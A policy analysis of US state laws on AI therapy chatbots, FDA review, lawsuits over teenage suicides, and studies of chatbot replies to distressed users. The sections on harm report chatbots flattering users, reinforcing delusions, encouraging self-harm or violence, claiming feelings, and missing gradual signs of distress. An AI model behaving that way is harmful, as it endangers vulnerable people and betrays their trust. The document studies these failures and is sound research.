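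Under this arrangement, reviewers found problems that a crisis protocol alone would miss. They noticed that the coach had started to side with clients in quarrels, partly because it retained so much of what they had told it. The company shortened the coach's memory, and the coach became less sycophantic. Reviewers also found that the system was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis lines unnecessarily, so they adjusted its thresholds.

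The evidence of benefit is much weaker than the account of the supervision. An AI model classified the client's language as becoming more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, and the client as seeming more motivated by the end in 64.9%. The paper gives no symptom scores and has no control group, and people often sound more cheerful at the end of a conversation than when they first describe a problem. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and the fifth is working with it on research. The company has an interest in showing that its product works and that clinicians don't need to check every message.

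Every client in this account has a human therapist, who hears about any emergency. A ban on all therapeutic communication by AI could rule out an AI coach that helps these clients practise therapy skills. In Illinois, the coach's legality would depend on whether this practice counts as therapeutic communication.

### Testing products instead of banning them

Instead of banning AI therapy, the government could require companies to prove that their products work. The FDA already does this for medical devices, including some that are only software. Federal law treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The agency judges that intent from the company's claims, labels and advertisements, and sometimes from the product's design.

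FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) applies this test to psychiatric conditions. An app is a device if its maker promises that it treats depression. Congress has excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, so the maker of a similar app might avoid review by promising "calm" or "resilience" instead. ChatGPT is not a device just because someone asks it about depression.

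A company with a new device usually has three routes to the market:

- **510(k) clearance** requires it to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.
- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices and demands the most evidence.

In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app that gives adults with depression lessons and exercises to use alongside antidepressants. Its designers wrote the lessons in advance, so reviewers could inspect what patients would see. A generative chatbot can write a new reply to every patient, so nobody can read all of its replies beforehand. Its maker may also want to replace the underlying model every few months. The FDA can approve a plan for certain changes in advance, but a new model might behave in ways the plan does not cover.

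On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about these problems. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on generally available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. It advised on the evidence needed before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and links with a patient's other care, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025).

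RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the panel was hesitant to recommend such a chatbot without a clinician's oversight for children or for people at risk of severe depression or suicide. Panel members were also concerned about a version sold without a prescription. The panel only gives advice, and the FDA had stated in its briefing paper that it was not proposing any policy change.

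In 2026 the law firm Steptoe reported that the FDA had cleared its first product in which a large language model talks to patients. The product was not for therapy, and its maker had won clearance by keeping the model out of medical decisions. A therapy chatbot can't easily do the same because it delivers the treatment by talking to the patient.

The FDA is also trying a looser approach in a pilot programme called TEMPO, which lets selected companies offer digital devices before they have the usual authorisation. One participant is SonderMind, whose behavioural health app is meant to supplement other care, according to *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by the consultancy Innolitics. Participating companies must still show that their products deserve clearance.

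Approval can also be too expensive for a small company. Woebot's maker shut down its app in June 2025, and the founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. If only large companies can afford the trials, approval may protect patients but leave them few products to choose from.

### How state bans would treat an approved chatbot

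The Illinois act has no exception for FDA-approved products, so it appears to prohibit even a chatbot the agency had approved to treat depression. A prescription might not make using the chatbot legal either, because licensed professionals in Illinois cannot legally let AI counsel their clients.

Nevada's act creates a different problem for a company seeking the FDA's approval. The company must tell the FDA that its chatbot treats a mental disorder and show that it was designed to do so. Those statements would help Nevada prove that the company had programmed the chatbot to provide professional mental health care. In Tennessee, the company could probably sell the chatbot if it did not present the chatbot as a qualified professional. Utah would allow it under the rules on disclosure, privacy and advertising that apply to other therapy chatbots.

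California already exempts some FDA-regulated products from its limits on treating children. The vetoed SB 903 would have done the same for AI therapy in general. Connecticut's exception for minors doesn't depend on the FDA, so a developer with FDA approval would still have to meet the state's own conditions.

The company could argue that federal law overrides a state ban. States may not impose requirements on a medical device that differ from or add to federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this rule firmly to devices with premarket approval, but much less so to devices cleared through the 510(k) route. A therapy chatbot might well take the De Novo route, where the answer is less certain. Illinois could reply that it is regulating who may practise therapy, which states have long done, and not how a company builds a device.

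An exception for FDA-approved products would avoid this dispute. It would also give companies a reason to run good trials, since a successful trial would let them sell their product in every state. Legislators could still require a clinician's supervision where FDA reviewers had found it necessary.

### Whether chatbots delay better care

Supporters of bans reply that a shortage of therapists is a reason to train and pay more of them. If a state treats chatbots as an acceptable substitute, insurers and school districts may feel less pressure to train and pay therapists. Nevada's rule against replacing school counsellors with chatbots guards against this in schools. If chatbots were accepted as a substitute, poorer families would be directed to them, while richer families could still pay for a therapist.

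Supporters also fear that people will put off care they need. Someone in the early stages of bipolar disorder might spend six months discussing his moods with a chatbot when he needed a diagnosis and medication. Dolan reported that the chatbot's users in the Kai trial became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. Perhaps they felt better and no longer needed it, but some may have given up on treatment that would have helped them more. The researchers did not track who later saw a therapist.

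Some of the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed used chatbots and also talked to a physician, so chatbots seem less likely to be simply replacing physicians for this group.

The demand for more funding is sound, but a ban does not fund any appointments. Training a new counsellor takes years, and people on waiting lists need help now. Illinois could spend more on therapists and still allow a chatbot that had passed a demanding trial. The concern that chatbots delay proper care is much more persuasive for a product with no such evidence, since the user may lose months and gain nothing. Researchers could measure that delay by offering a chatbot to half the people on a waiting list and comparing how many in each half still came to their first appointment.

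## How much harm chatbots do to people in distress

Some people have died, or lost touch with reality, after long conversations with chatbots, but people disagree about how much the chatbots contributed. A chatbot harmed someone if the person would have been better off without it or with a different one, so estimates of harm depend on which alternative is used. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) considers both alternatives, comparing the person's situation with having no AI companion and with having one that was more responsibly designed.

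The case for a ban is usually harder to prove than the case for safeguards, because it requires evidence that people in distress would do better with no chatbot at all, rather than only that a safer chatbot would have done less damage.

### Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a fictional character, and that the company had built the product without adequate protection for children. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

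In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of those claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents had not known he was in crisis. The Public's Radio reported that when they looked through his phone after his death, they found long conversations in which he had confided his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

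Both families testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September 2025, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Matthew Raine said in his written testimony (2025) that ChatGPT had spent months "coaching" his son towards suicide. He also told senators that it had offered to write a suicide note. Garcia accused Character.AI of putting growth ahead of safety, and a mother who testified as Jane Doe said that her son had begun to injure himself after using the same platform, according to CADE's *Parents tell congress AI chatbots put children at risk*. The hearing did not test these accounts as a court would, with the full transcripts and expert witnesses from both sides.

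OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also said that the family had quoted the conversations selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, The Decoder reported, so the public cannot check either side's reading of them.

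The two accounts partly overlap. Both sides accept that Adam told ChatGPT he was suicidal. ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline 100 times and still have encouraged him to hide his distress in other replies. OpenAI said on the day of the suit that some of its safeguards might fail in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that he would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, but they are not evidence that its replies were safe. If OpenAI's count is right, more than 100 referrals did not prevent his death, so state laws that require little more than a referral may not protect users in distress.

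In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*). Garcia's suit was among them. Google was a defendant because of its close ties to Character.AI and its founders. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing even if it won, so the settlement doesn't establish what part the chatbot played in Sewell's death, and no jury will now decide that.

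### The suits still before the courts

The Raines' suit against OpenAI continues, and many other suits have followed. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that these suits allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

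A month later the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Police said her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to another report by Fortune (2025).

The Superior Court of California (2026) has since grouped the state-court cases under one judge, although Matthew Raine opposed this. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group included 33 suits by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A federal judge has refused to halt a separate wrongful-death case while the state-court cases continue, the Daily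 Journal reported. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If that is true, OpenAI could not point to earlier risk factors the way it has in Adam Raine's case. Mathias died six months after OpenAI announced that it had trained its model to respond better to distress. The family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into bleak philosophical conversations over several months. So far, only the family's side has described these conversations in detail. Tech Justice Law filed two other suits in the same week as this one, for living plaintiffs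 who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

The families suing OpenAI and the company are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. They must prove causation in either case. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the litigation on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

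Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents and complete transcripts, which researchers rarely see. But lawsuits are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because lawyers choose the cases with the worst transcripts, and conversations that talk someone out of suicide don't lead to lawsuits.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation that includes explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company was then reporting about 800 million weekly users worldwide, so those shares amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

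These figures estimate how many people bring a crisis to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. In federal surveys, about one US adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users whatever it does. The estimates also depend on software that classifies conversations, and such software makes mistakes. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) checked by hand every message their own AI classifier had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. They recommend "a healthy uncertainty" about proportions that companies calculate this way.

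In a late 2025 survey, 37% of 2,000 UK adults told the charity Mental Health UK that they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% had found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. That 9% is fewer than 70 people, some of whom might have had such thoughts anyway. It is still too large a share to dismiss, and it suggests that chatbots may help some distressed people and hurt others.

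### Deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

RAND's estimate that 8.2 million Americans aged 12 to 21 have asked a chatbot for mental health advice makes it possible to work out roughly how many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 at 11.0 per 100,000 in 2021. The age ranges differ a little, but the rate is close enough for a rough calculation:

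8,200,000 × 11.0 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 900 deaths a year

At the average suicide rate, about 17 people who ask chatbots for help when they feel sad or anxious would die each week. The true number is probably higher, because these people are more likely than average to be at risk. If their risk were double the average, about 1,800 would die each year, and many would leave behind records of unhappy conversations with a chatbot. We therefore can't conclude from a few dozen such deaths in the news that chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

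National suicide totals can't show that chatbots are safe, either. About 900 suicides would be expected in this group each year, and chance alone could easily move that total by 40 or more from one year to the next. If chatbots increased suicides in the group by 5%, or 45 deaths a year, researchers looking only at national totals would struggle to detect the increase. They would have just as much trouble detecting the effect if chatbots saved 45 lives.

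The calculation explains why a young person who died might have talked to a chatbot about suicide, but not why the chatbot encouraged him, if it did. A transcript that shows encouragement is evidence of a fault in the product, whether or not the national rate has changed. It can also help a jury decide what happened to one person. A court can decide whether a chatbot contributed substantially to one death without knowing how chatbots affect young people in general.

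### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without waiting for someone to be harmed. The early tests mostly used a single message. In a RAND study published on the day the Raines sued, McBain and others asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 30 questions about suicide at different levels of risk. The chatbots consistently declined to answer the most dangerous questions directly, but their answers to the rest did not become more cautious as the risk rose. McBain told Fortune (2025) that "we need some guardrails". In another 2025 test, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of short descriptions of people with common mental health symptoms, compared with 7% for sixteen human therapists.

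Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones in a 2025 study that JCOTS describes. Researchers posing as adolescents in a health crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault, wrote to 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. They gave a referral to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots.

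All of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 followed its rules on delusion, psychosis and mania in 93% of test conversations, up from 27%. Anthropic reported that the share of appropriate responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 56% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 86% with Opus 4.5. The companies chose these tests, and OpenAI also wrote the rules that GPT-5 had to follow.

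The newest independent test, by Peart and colleagues at the University of Oxford, examined how chatbots handle distress that users reveal gradually while talking about something else. People often reveal distress this way, and tests that use single messages cannot detect whether chatbots miss it. The researchers worked with three mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each scenario, a user asks for everyday help over 21 messages, such as what to cook or how to reply to a friend, and also gives five signs of distress. In a depression scenario, these are poor sleep, little appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people.

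In half of the comparison, the user gave all five signs in the last message, and in the other half, the user gave one sign in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond at the end, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety. They almost never expected a weaker response when the signs were spread out. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026.

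| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The results in the last column look less bleak. GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard in only 3% of the conversations where signs were spread out, but it suggested some kind of support in 71% of them. The workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios, but other experts might not. In an earlier study, three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies agreed poorly with one another. Grok's result is harder to excuse because 57% of its replies in the conversations with spread-out signs did not acknowledge the distress.

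Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies, and its maker also makes the two models that scored best. One of the researchers separately graded 80 replies and agreed closely with Claude's grades, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. The researchers ran the models without the instructions, memory and safety software that consumer products add, and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. ChatGPT might therefore do better or worse than GPT-5.5 did in this test. The test did not include Google's Gemini, and developers have released newer models since July.

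None of the scenarios included a plan to end one's life, so the results provide little evidence about how these models respond to an open statement of suicidal intent, which they may handle much better. The results are more relevant to the crisis protocols that New York and California require, because an operator could follow those protocols fully and still miss every user in this study.

Mental health staff also miss such signs. Among 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with UK mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. A chatbot that fails to detect danger may be no worse than an overworked clinic. That comparison does not excuse a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and tests of whether a model detects distress cannot measure how often chatbots do this.

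### Conversations that became delusional

Records of real conversations are better evidence of what chatbots say to people whose mental health is deteriorating. Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some came through a support group for such users, and others had appeared in news stories. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages were exchanged with GPT-4o.

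The team drew up 28 categories of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. An AI model sorted the messages into these categories, and its labels matched the researchers' about 78% of the time in a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas were very important, for example that an idea could be worth billions. In 21.2%, the chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings.

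Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%, or about seven messages. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper gives two rates of encouragement, 33.3% and 17%. The 33.3% figure is probably correct, since it appears in both the introduction and the detailed results, and 17% is close to the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. JCOTS also uses 33.3%.

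These percentages do not measure the risk to an ordinary user. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed and left out logs that showed no delusions. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well, so they could not tell whether flattery was more common in the conversations of people who were harmed. Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, but that may be because users who are already attached to a chatbot are likely both to say so and to keep talking.

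In the logs, chatbots did reinforce these users' delusions. One user believed that an AI company had destroyed his AI girlfriend. When he spoke of killing people there, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then described the violence as "retribution". A good friend or a therapist would have challenged the belief. This exchange is strong evidence that a better-designed chatbot would have responded more safely, but weaker evidence that he would have been well with no chatbot, because people had delusions about machines long before chatbots existed.

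Clinicians have begun to report similar cases. One team searched a large collection of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed their mental health. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises connected with chatbots within a year, according to JCOTS. These counts are minimums, since psychiatrists who never ask about chatbots won't record their use, but they also include people who might have fallen ill anyway. A patient who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend all night talking to a chatbot, so heavy use can be a symptom of the illness as well as a cause.

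### Loneliness and dependence

Randomised experiments can separate cause from effect, but so far they have done so only for milder outcomes, such as loneliness. In a four-week study of 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but did not control how long they talked, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more.

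Two later experiments varied how much the chatbot flattered users. In one, 1,364 US adults used an assistant for three weeks, and those given a deliberately sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. In the other, a representative sample of 3,000 people found conversations with humans more effortful and less satisfying after an AI had praised them uncritically. Both experiments assigned the flattering chatbot at random, so the flattery probably caused these changes.

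The effects found in the experiments are changes in preference and satisfaction among members of the public, not suicides or psychotic episodes among people who were already ill. Someone who finds her friends a little more tiring after three weeks may recover as soon as she stops using the chatbot, or may drift further from them over a year. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to encourage suicide, so to study the gravest harms they will have to follow large numbers of users over time and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less or use safer ones.

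### Virginia's case for legislating without proof

JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, reviewed this evidence in August 2026. It found that research increasingly links chatbot use with emotional harm, but found little evidence of cause and effect across the population. Most studies have been small or short, and companies change their models so often that a finding from 2022 may not apply to the same chatbot in 2024. Separating a chatbot's influence from everything else in a troubled person's life is also difficult.

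The commission recommended legislation anyway, largely because of the experience with social media. Researchers have studied social media's effect on teenagers for many years, but a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies found only a small negative association, based mostly on weak research. Meanwhile, companies promised to protect children, but the protections repeatedly failed to work as described. The companies kept their data private, so much of what the public knows about the platforms' safety came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. The commission fears that legislators would have to wait just as long for proof about chatbots.

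It also cites evidence submitted to the UK government that serious harm to individuals has historically been enough to change the rules for unsafe products. A regulator can recall a cot that has trapped several babies without first showing that infant deaths have risen nationally. The comparison works well for a chatbot that encourages suicide, since the fault is visible in the transcript and nobody benefits from it. It is less convincing for a chatbot's constant availability or warm tone, which may comfort one user and isolate another. JCOTS accepts that such features can have either effect.

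An untested law can also do harm, and the weaker the evidence for it, the more important it is to consider the harm it would do if it were a mistake. Requiring a chatbot not to encourage self-harm does users almost no harm, even if such encouragement turns out to be very rare, but taking chatbots away from people in distress could deprive some of them of their only source of support. The evidence of harm so far is therefore a much better argument for the first kind of rule than for a general ban. That evidence also comes mainly from general-purpose and companion chatbots, which most therapy laws leave on the market.

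JCOTS also proposes using the law to collect the missing evidence. Companies would report harmful incidents and users' complaints to state health agencies, local mental health services would record crises connected with digital products, and the commission would review the results after a year. Like the lawsuits, incident reports alone would cover people who came to harm without showing how similar people fared. Independent researchers would also need access to anonymised data on ordinary users, including those who told a chatbot they were suicidal and later recovered.

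## Whether a law can separate therapy from conversation

People who ask chatbots for mental health advice mostly use general-purpose ones, whose makers do not call them therapists. In a Pew survey that JCOTS cites, 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who sought emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship.

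Many therapy laws depend on what a company offers, advertises or programs. A legislator who wants to cover more chatbot conversations has to define therapy in words that don't also describe ordinary comfort, which is difficult because the techniques overlap. A counsellor might teach a client to breathe slowly and to question a gloomy thought, but people might also learn these techniques from a swimming coach or a self-help book.

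With human therapists, the setting usually shows whether a conversation is therapy, because therapy involves an appointment, a fee and a file. The setting doesn't show this with a chatbot, because a user types into the same box whether she wants a recipe or is having a panic attack.

### What each law tests

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, so it applies to companies that sell treatment under another name. But "improve" is broad, and read literally it could include a running club. A court might instead decide that a provider must aim specifically at mental health, in which case ChatGPT would probably fall outside the act unless OpenAI promoted it for that purpose.

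The Illinois act also contains a broader term, "therapeutic communication", which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. Chatbots do this constantly. But the term affects only what licensed professionals may let AI do, and only in clinical or professional settings, so it doesn't outlaw comforting messages from ordinary chatbots.

California's vetoed SB 903 narrowed the Illinois wording. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July version covered services to "diagnose or treat" a disorder, omitting "improve", and excluded general wellness education from its definition of therapeutic communication. The bill would not have covered the running club, but advice on sleeping better would still have been hard to classify if the person asking had undiagnosed depression.

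The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from claiming, "explicitly or implicitly", that a system can provide professional mental health care, and separately bars systems "specifically programmed" to provide it. Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025) paraphrases the second provision more loosely, as covering systems "designed to provide" such care. The statute's word "specifically" makes it much harder to argue that the provision covers a general-purpose model on the grounds that it is designed to do almost everything, including counselling.

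Safety training makes Nevada's second test harder to apply. OpenAI has trained a model to calm frightened users and suggest professional help, which probably doesn't count as programming it to treat them. But the more a company trains its model for these conversations, the easier it becomes to argue that it has programmed the model to provide care. A company that does this training could therefore face more legal risk than one that doesn't.

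Tennessee prohibits a company from advertising or representing to the public that an AI system "is, or is able to act as" a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). An investigator can often check this by reading the company's website. It is less clear whether a claim that a chatbot makes to one user in a private conversation is a representation "to the public".

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those with a therapist if its supplier represents, "or a reasonable person would believe", that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Coverage therefore depends partly on public opinion. If most people come to believe that ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety, the law could apply to it without OpenAI changing anything.

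New York and California define the chatbots they regulate partly by the relationship they offer users. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) requires all three of memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue, so a company could avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. The California Legislature's SB 243 requires only that a chatbot be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship. Neither law covers a chatbot that keeps no memory and can't sustain a relationship, even though someone might turn to it in a crisis.

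Connecticut's test covers only operators with substandard precautions. The Connecticut General Assembly enacted it in place of the bill's stricter test of foreseeable capability, which would have covered almost every language model. Even official summaries describe the stricter test. The attorney general's office, which will enforce the law, spoke of programs "capable of" offering such services, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), and a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) uses the same words.

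### Exemptions for self-help, religion and peer support

Illinois exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials, but a chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders. A priest may therefore comfort a grieving parishioner without a licence, but an AI character called Father Michael probably isn't covered. Peer support must come from people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, which software doesn't have.

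A workbook on anxiety counts as self-help material, but if a chatbot takes a reader through the same workbook and answers her questions, a court might treat that as a service instead.

Nevada's exemption mentions self-help "products", a word that fits software better. But the exemption protects only advertisements and other statements about those products. A company could lawfully advertise a self-help chatbot for anxiety and still break the separate rule on what it programs the chatbot to do.

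Utah's exclusion for scripted material is easier to apply. A company loses it if a generative model rephrases a guided meditation for each listener.

Unlike Illinois, Connecticut includes "peer or recovery supports" in its definition of a mental health service, so operators must try to stop most companion chatbots from offering these to minors. The definition also includes crisis intervention, although operators must have a crisis protocol for every user. The chatbot must therefore refer a suicidal 15-year-old to help without counseling her, and the act doesn't specify when a referral becomes an intervention.

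### One reply from three products

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has felt hopeless for weeks. The chatbot suggests a breathing exercise, then suggests that she write down the thought "nothing will get better" and list the evidence for and against it, a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. She hasn't mentioned suicide, and the operator has reason to know her age.

She might receive this reply from any of three products:

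- a general-purpose chatbot that remembers past conversations and whose maker claims nothing about mental health;
- a character named "Psychologist" on a companion platform, which another user of the platform created;
- a therapy chatbot that a company built and sells as a programme for depression, with no licensed professional involved and no claim to be a therapist.

The table applies six laws to the reply, treating Connecticut's as already in force. "Open" marks a question that the statute's wording doesn't settle.

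| Law | General-purpose chatbot | "Psychologist" character | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Open: is this a service to "improve" mental health? | Probably barred | Barred |
| Nevada | Probably allowed | Probably barred. Open: is the platform responsible for a user's character? | Barred |
| Tennessee | Allowed | Probably barred. Open: has the platform made a claim "to the public"? | Allowed |
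| Utah | Allowed. Open: do the rules for therapy chatbots apply? | Allowed; those rules probably apply | Allowed under those rules |
| New York | Allowed. Open: do the companion rules apply? | Allowed; the companion rules apply if it has all three features | Allowed. Open: do the companion rules apply? |
| Connecticut | Open: is this a "mental health service"? | Operator probably must try to prevent it | Allowed if the product meets the act's four conditions |

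The state laws are clearest on the therapy chatbot, but they conflict. Illinois and Nevada bar it because of what it does, while Tennessee allows it because the company never presents it as a professional.

Most of the evidence against the "Psychologist" character is its name. The platform could reply that a user chose the name and that an on-screen notice labels every character as fictional. Nevada's act covers a company that makes a claim itself or "knowingly" causes its system to make one. A platform that kept recommending the character after complaints would struggle to show that it didn't know. In Utah, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would expect real help from a fictional psychologist. A 15-year-old might expect it even if most adults would not.

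None of the six laws clearly bars the general-purpose chatbot's reply. Connecticut's comes closest, because its definition of a mental health service includes "counseling" and any service that would require a licence if a human provided it. But the definition also refers to a patient's "psychiatric disability", and the girl has no diagnosis and isn't a patient. Even if the reply is a mental health service, one reply doesn't prove a violation, because the operator's duty is to have adequate preventive measures.

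California's SB 243 would probably cover the general-purpose chatbot and the "Psychologist" character, and perhaps the therapy chatbot, but it wouldn't forbid the reply. Once SB 1119's limits on treating children take effect in July 2027, California will face much the same question as Connecticut: whether a breathing exercise and a list of evidence amount to treatment.

The answer may change if the girl returns every evening for a month and the general-purpose chatbot sets her exercises, tracks her mood and revises the plan when she stops improving. This looks much more like therapy, and the Illinois and Connecticut definitions fit it better. Nevada's design test may still not cover it, because nobody specifically programmed the chatbot to treat her.

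A course of treatment over time is a better sign of therapy than any single technique. It is also harder to detect, because the operator would have to follow a teenager's private conversations for weeks to find out whether its chatbot had started treating her.

### Whether the laws cover ChatGPT

Lawyers have reached different conclusions about whether state laws cover general-purpose chatbots, partly because the laws' definitions differ. Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* says New York's law covers "companion-style AI, not basic chatbots". ChatGPT is harder to classify if it remembers a user's troubles and asks about them unprompted, although OpenAI could still rely on the law's exclusion for efficiency and research tools.

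Crowell & Moring called the definition of a companion chatbot in California's SB 243 broad, but JCOTS reports that some analysts expect its long list of exemptions to exclude mainstream chatbots. The wording supports the broad reading. The main exemption covers a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity and technical assistance, and people use ChatGPT for much more than that. ChatGPT also appears capable of meeting social needs. In a 2025 UK survey of teenagers about AI companions, 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred one.

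DLA Piper wrote that the stricter Connecticut bill "appears to sweep in every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers". The enacted definition of a companion is narrower, and Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) finds that it aligns closely with those of California, New York and three other states. It is closer to California's than to New York's because a chatbot can meet it without asking unprompted questions, so ChatGPT is more likely to count as a companion in Connecticut than in New York. Morrison Foerster adds that Idaho and Iowa may cover more products than any of these states, since their laws don't require a sustained relationship.

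Connecticut also excludes a developer that supplies a model to another company, to the extent that the developer doesn't solely determine how the public will use it. If a start-up builds a companion app on OpenAI's model, the start-up, not OpenAI, would normally have to comply. OpenAI would remain responsible for ChatGPT, which it offers directly to the public.

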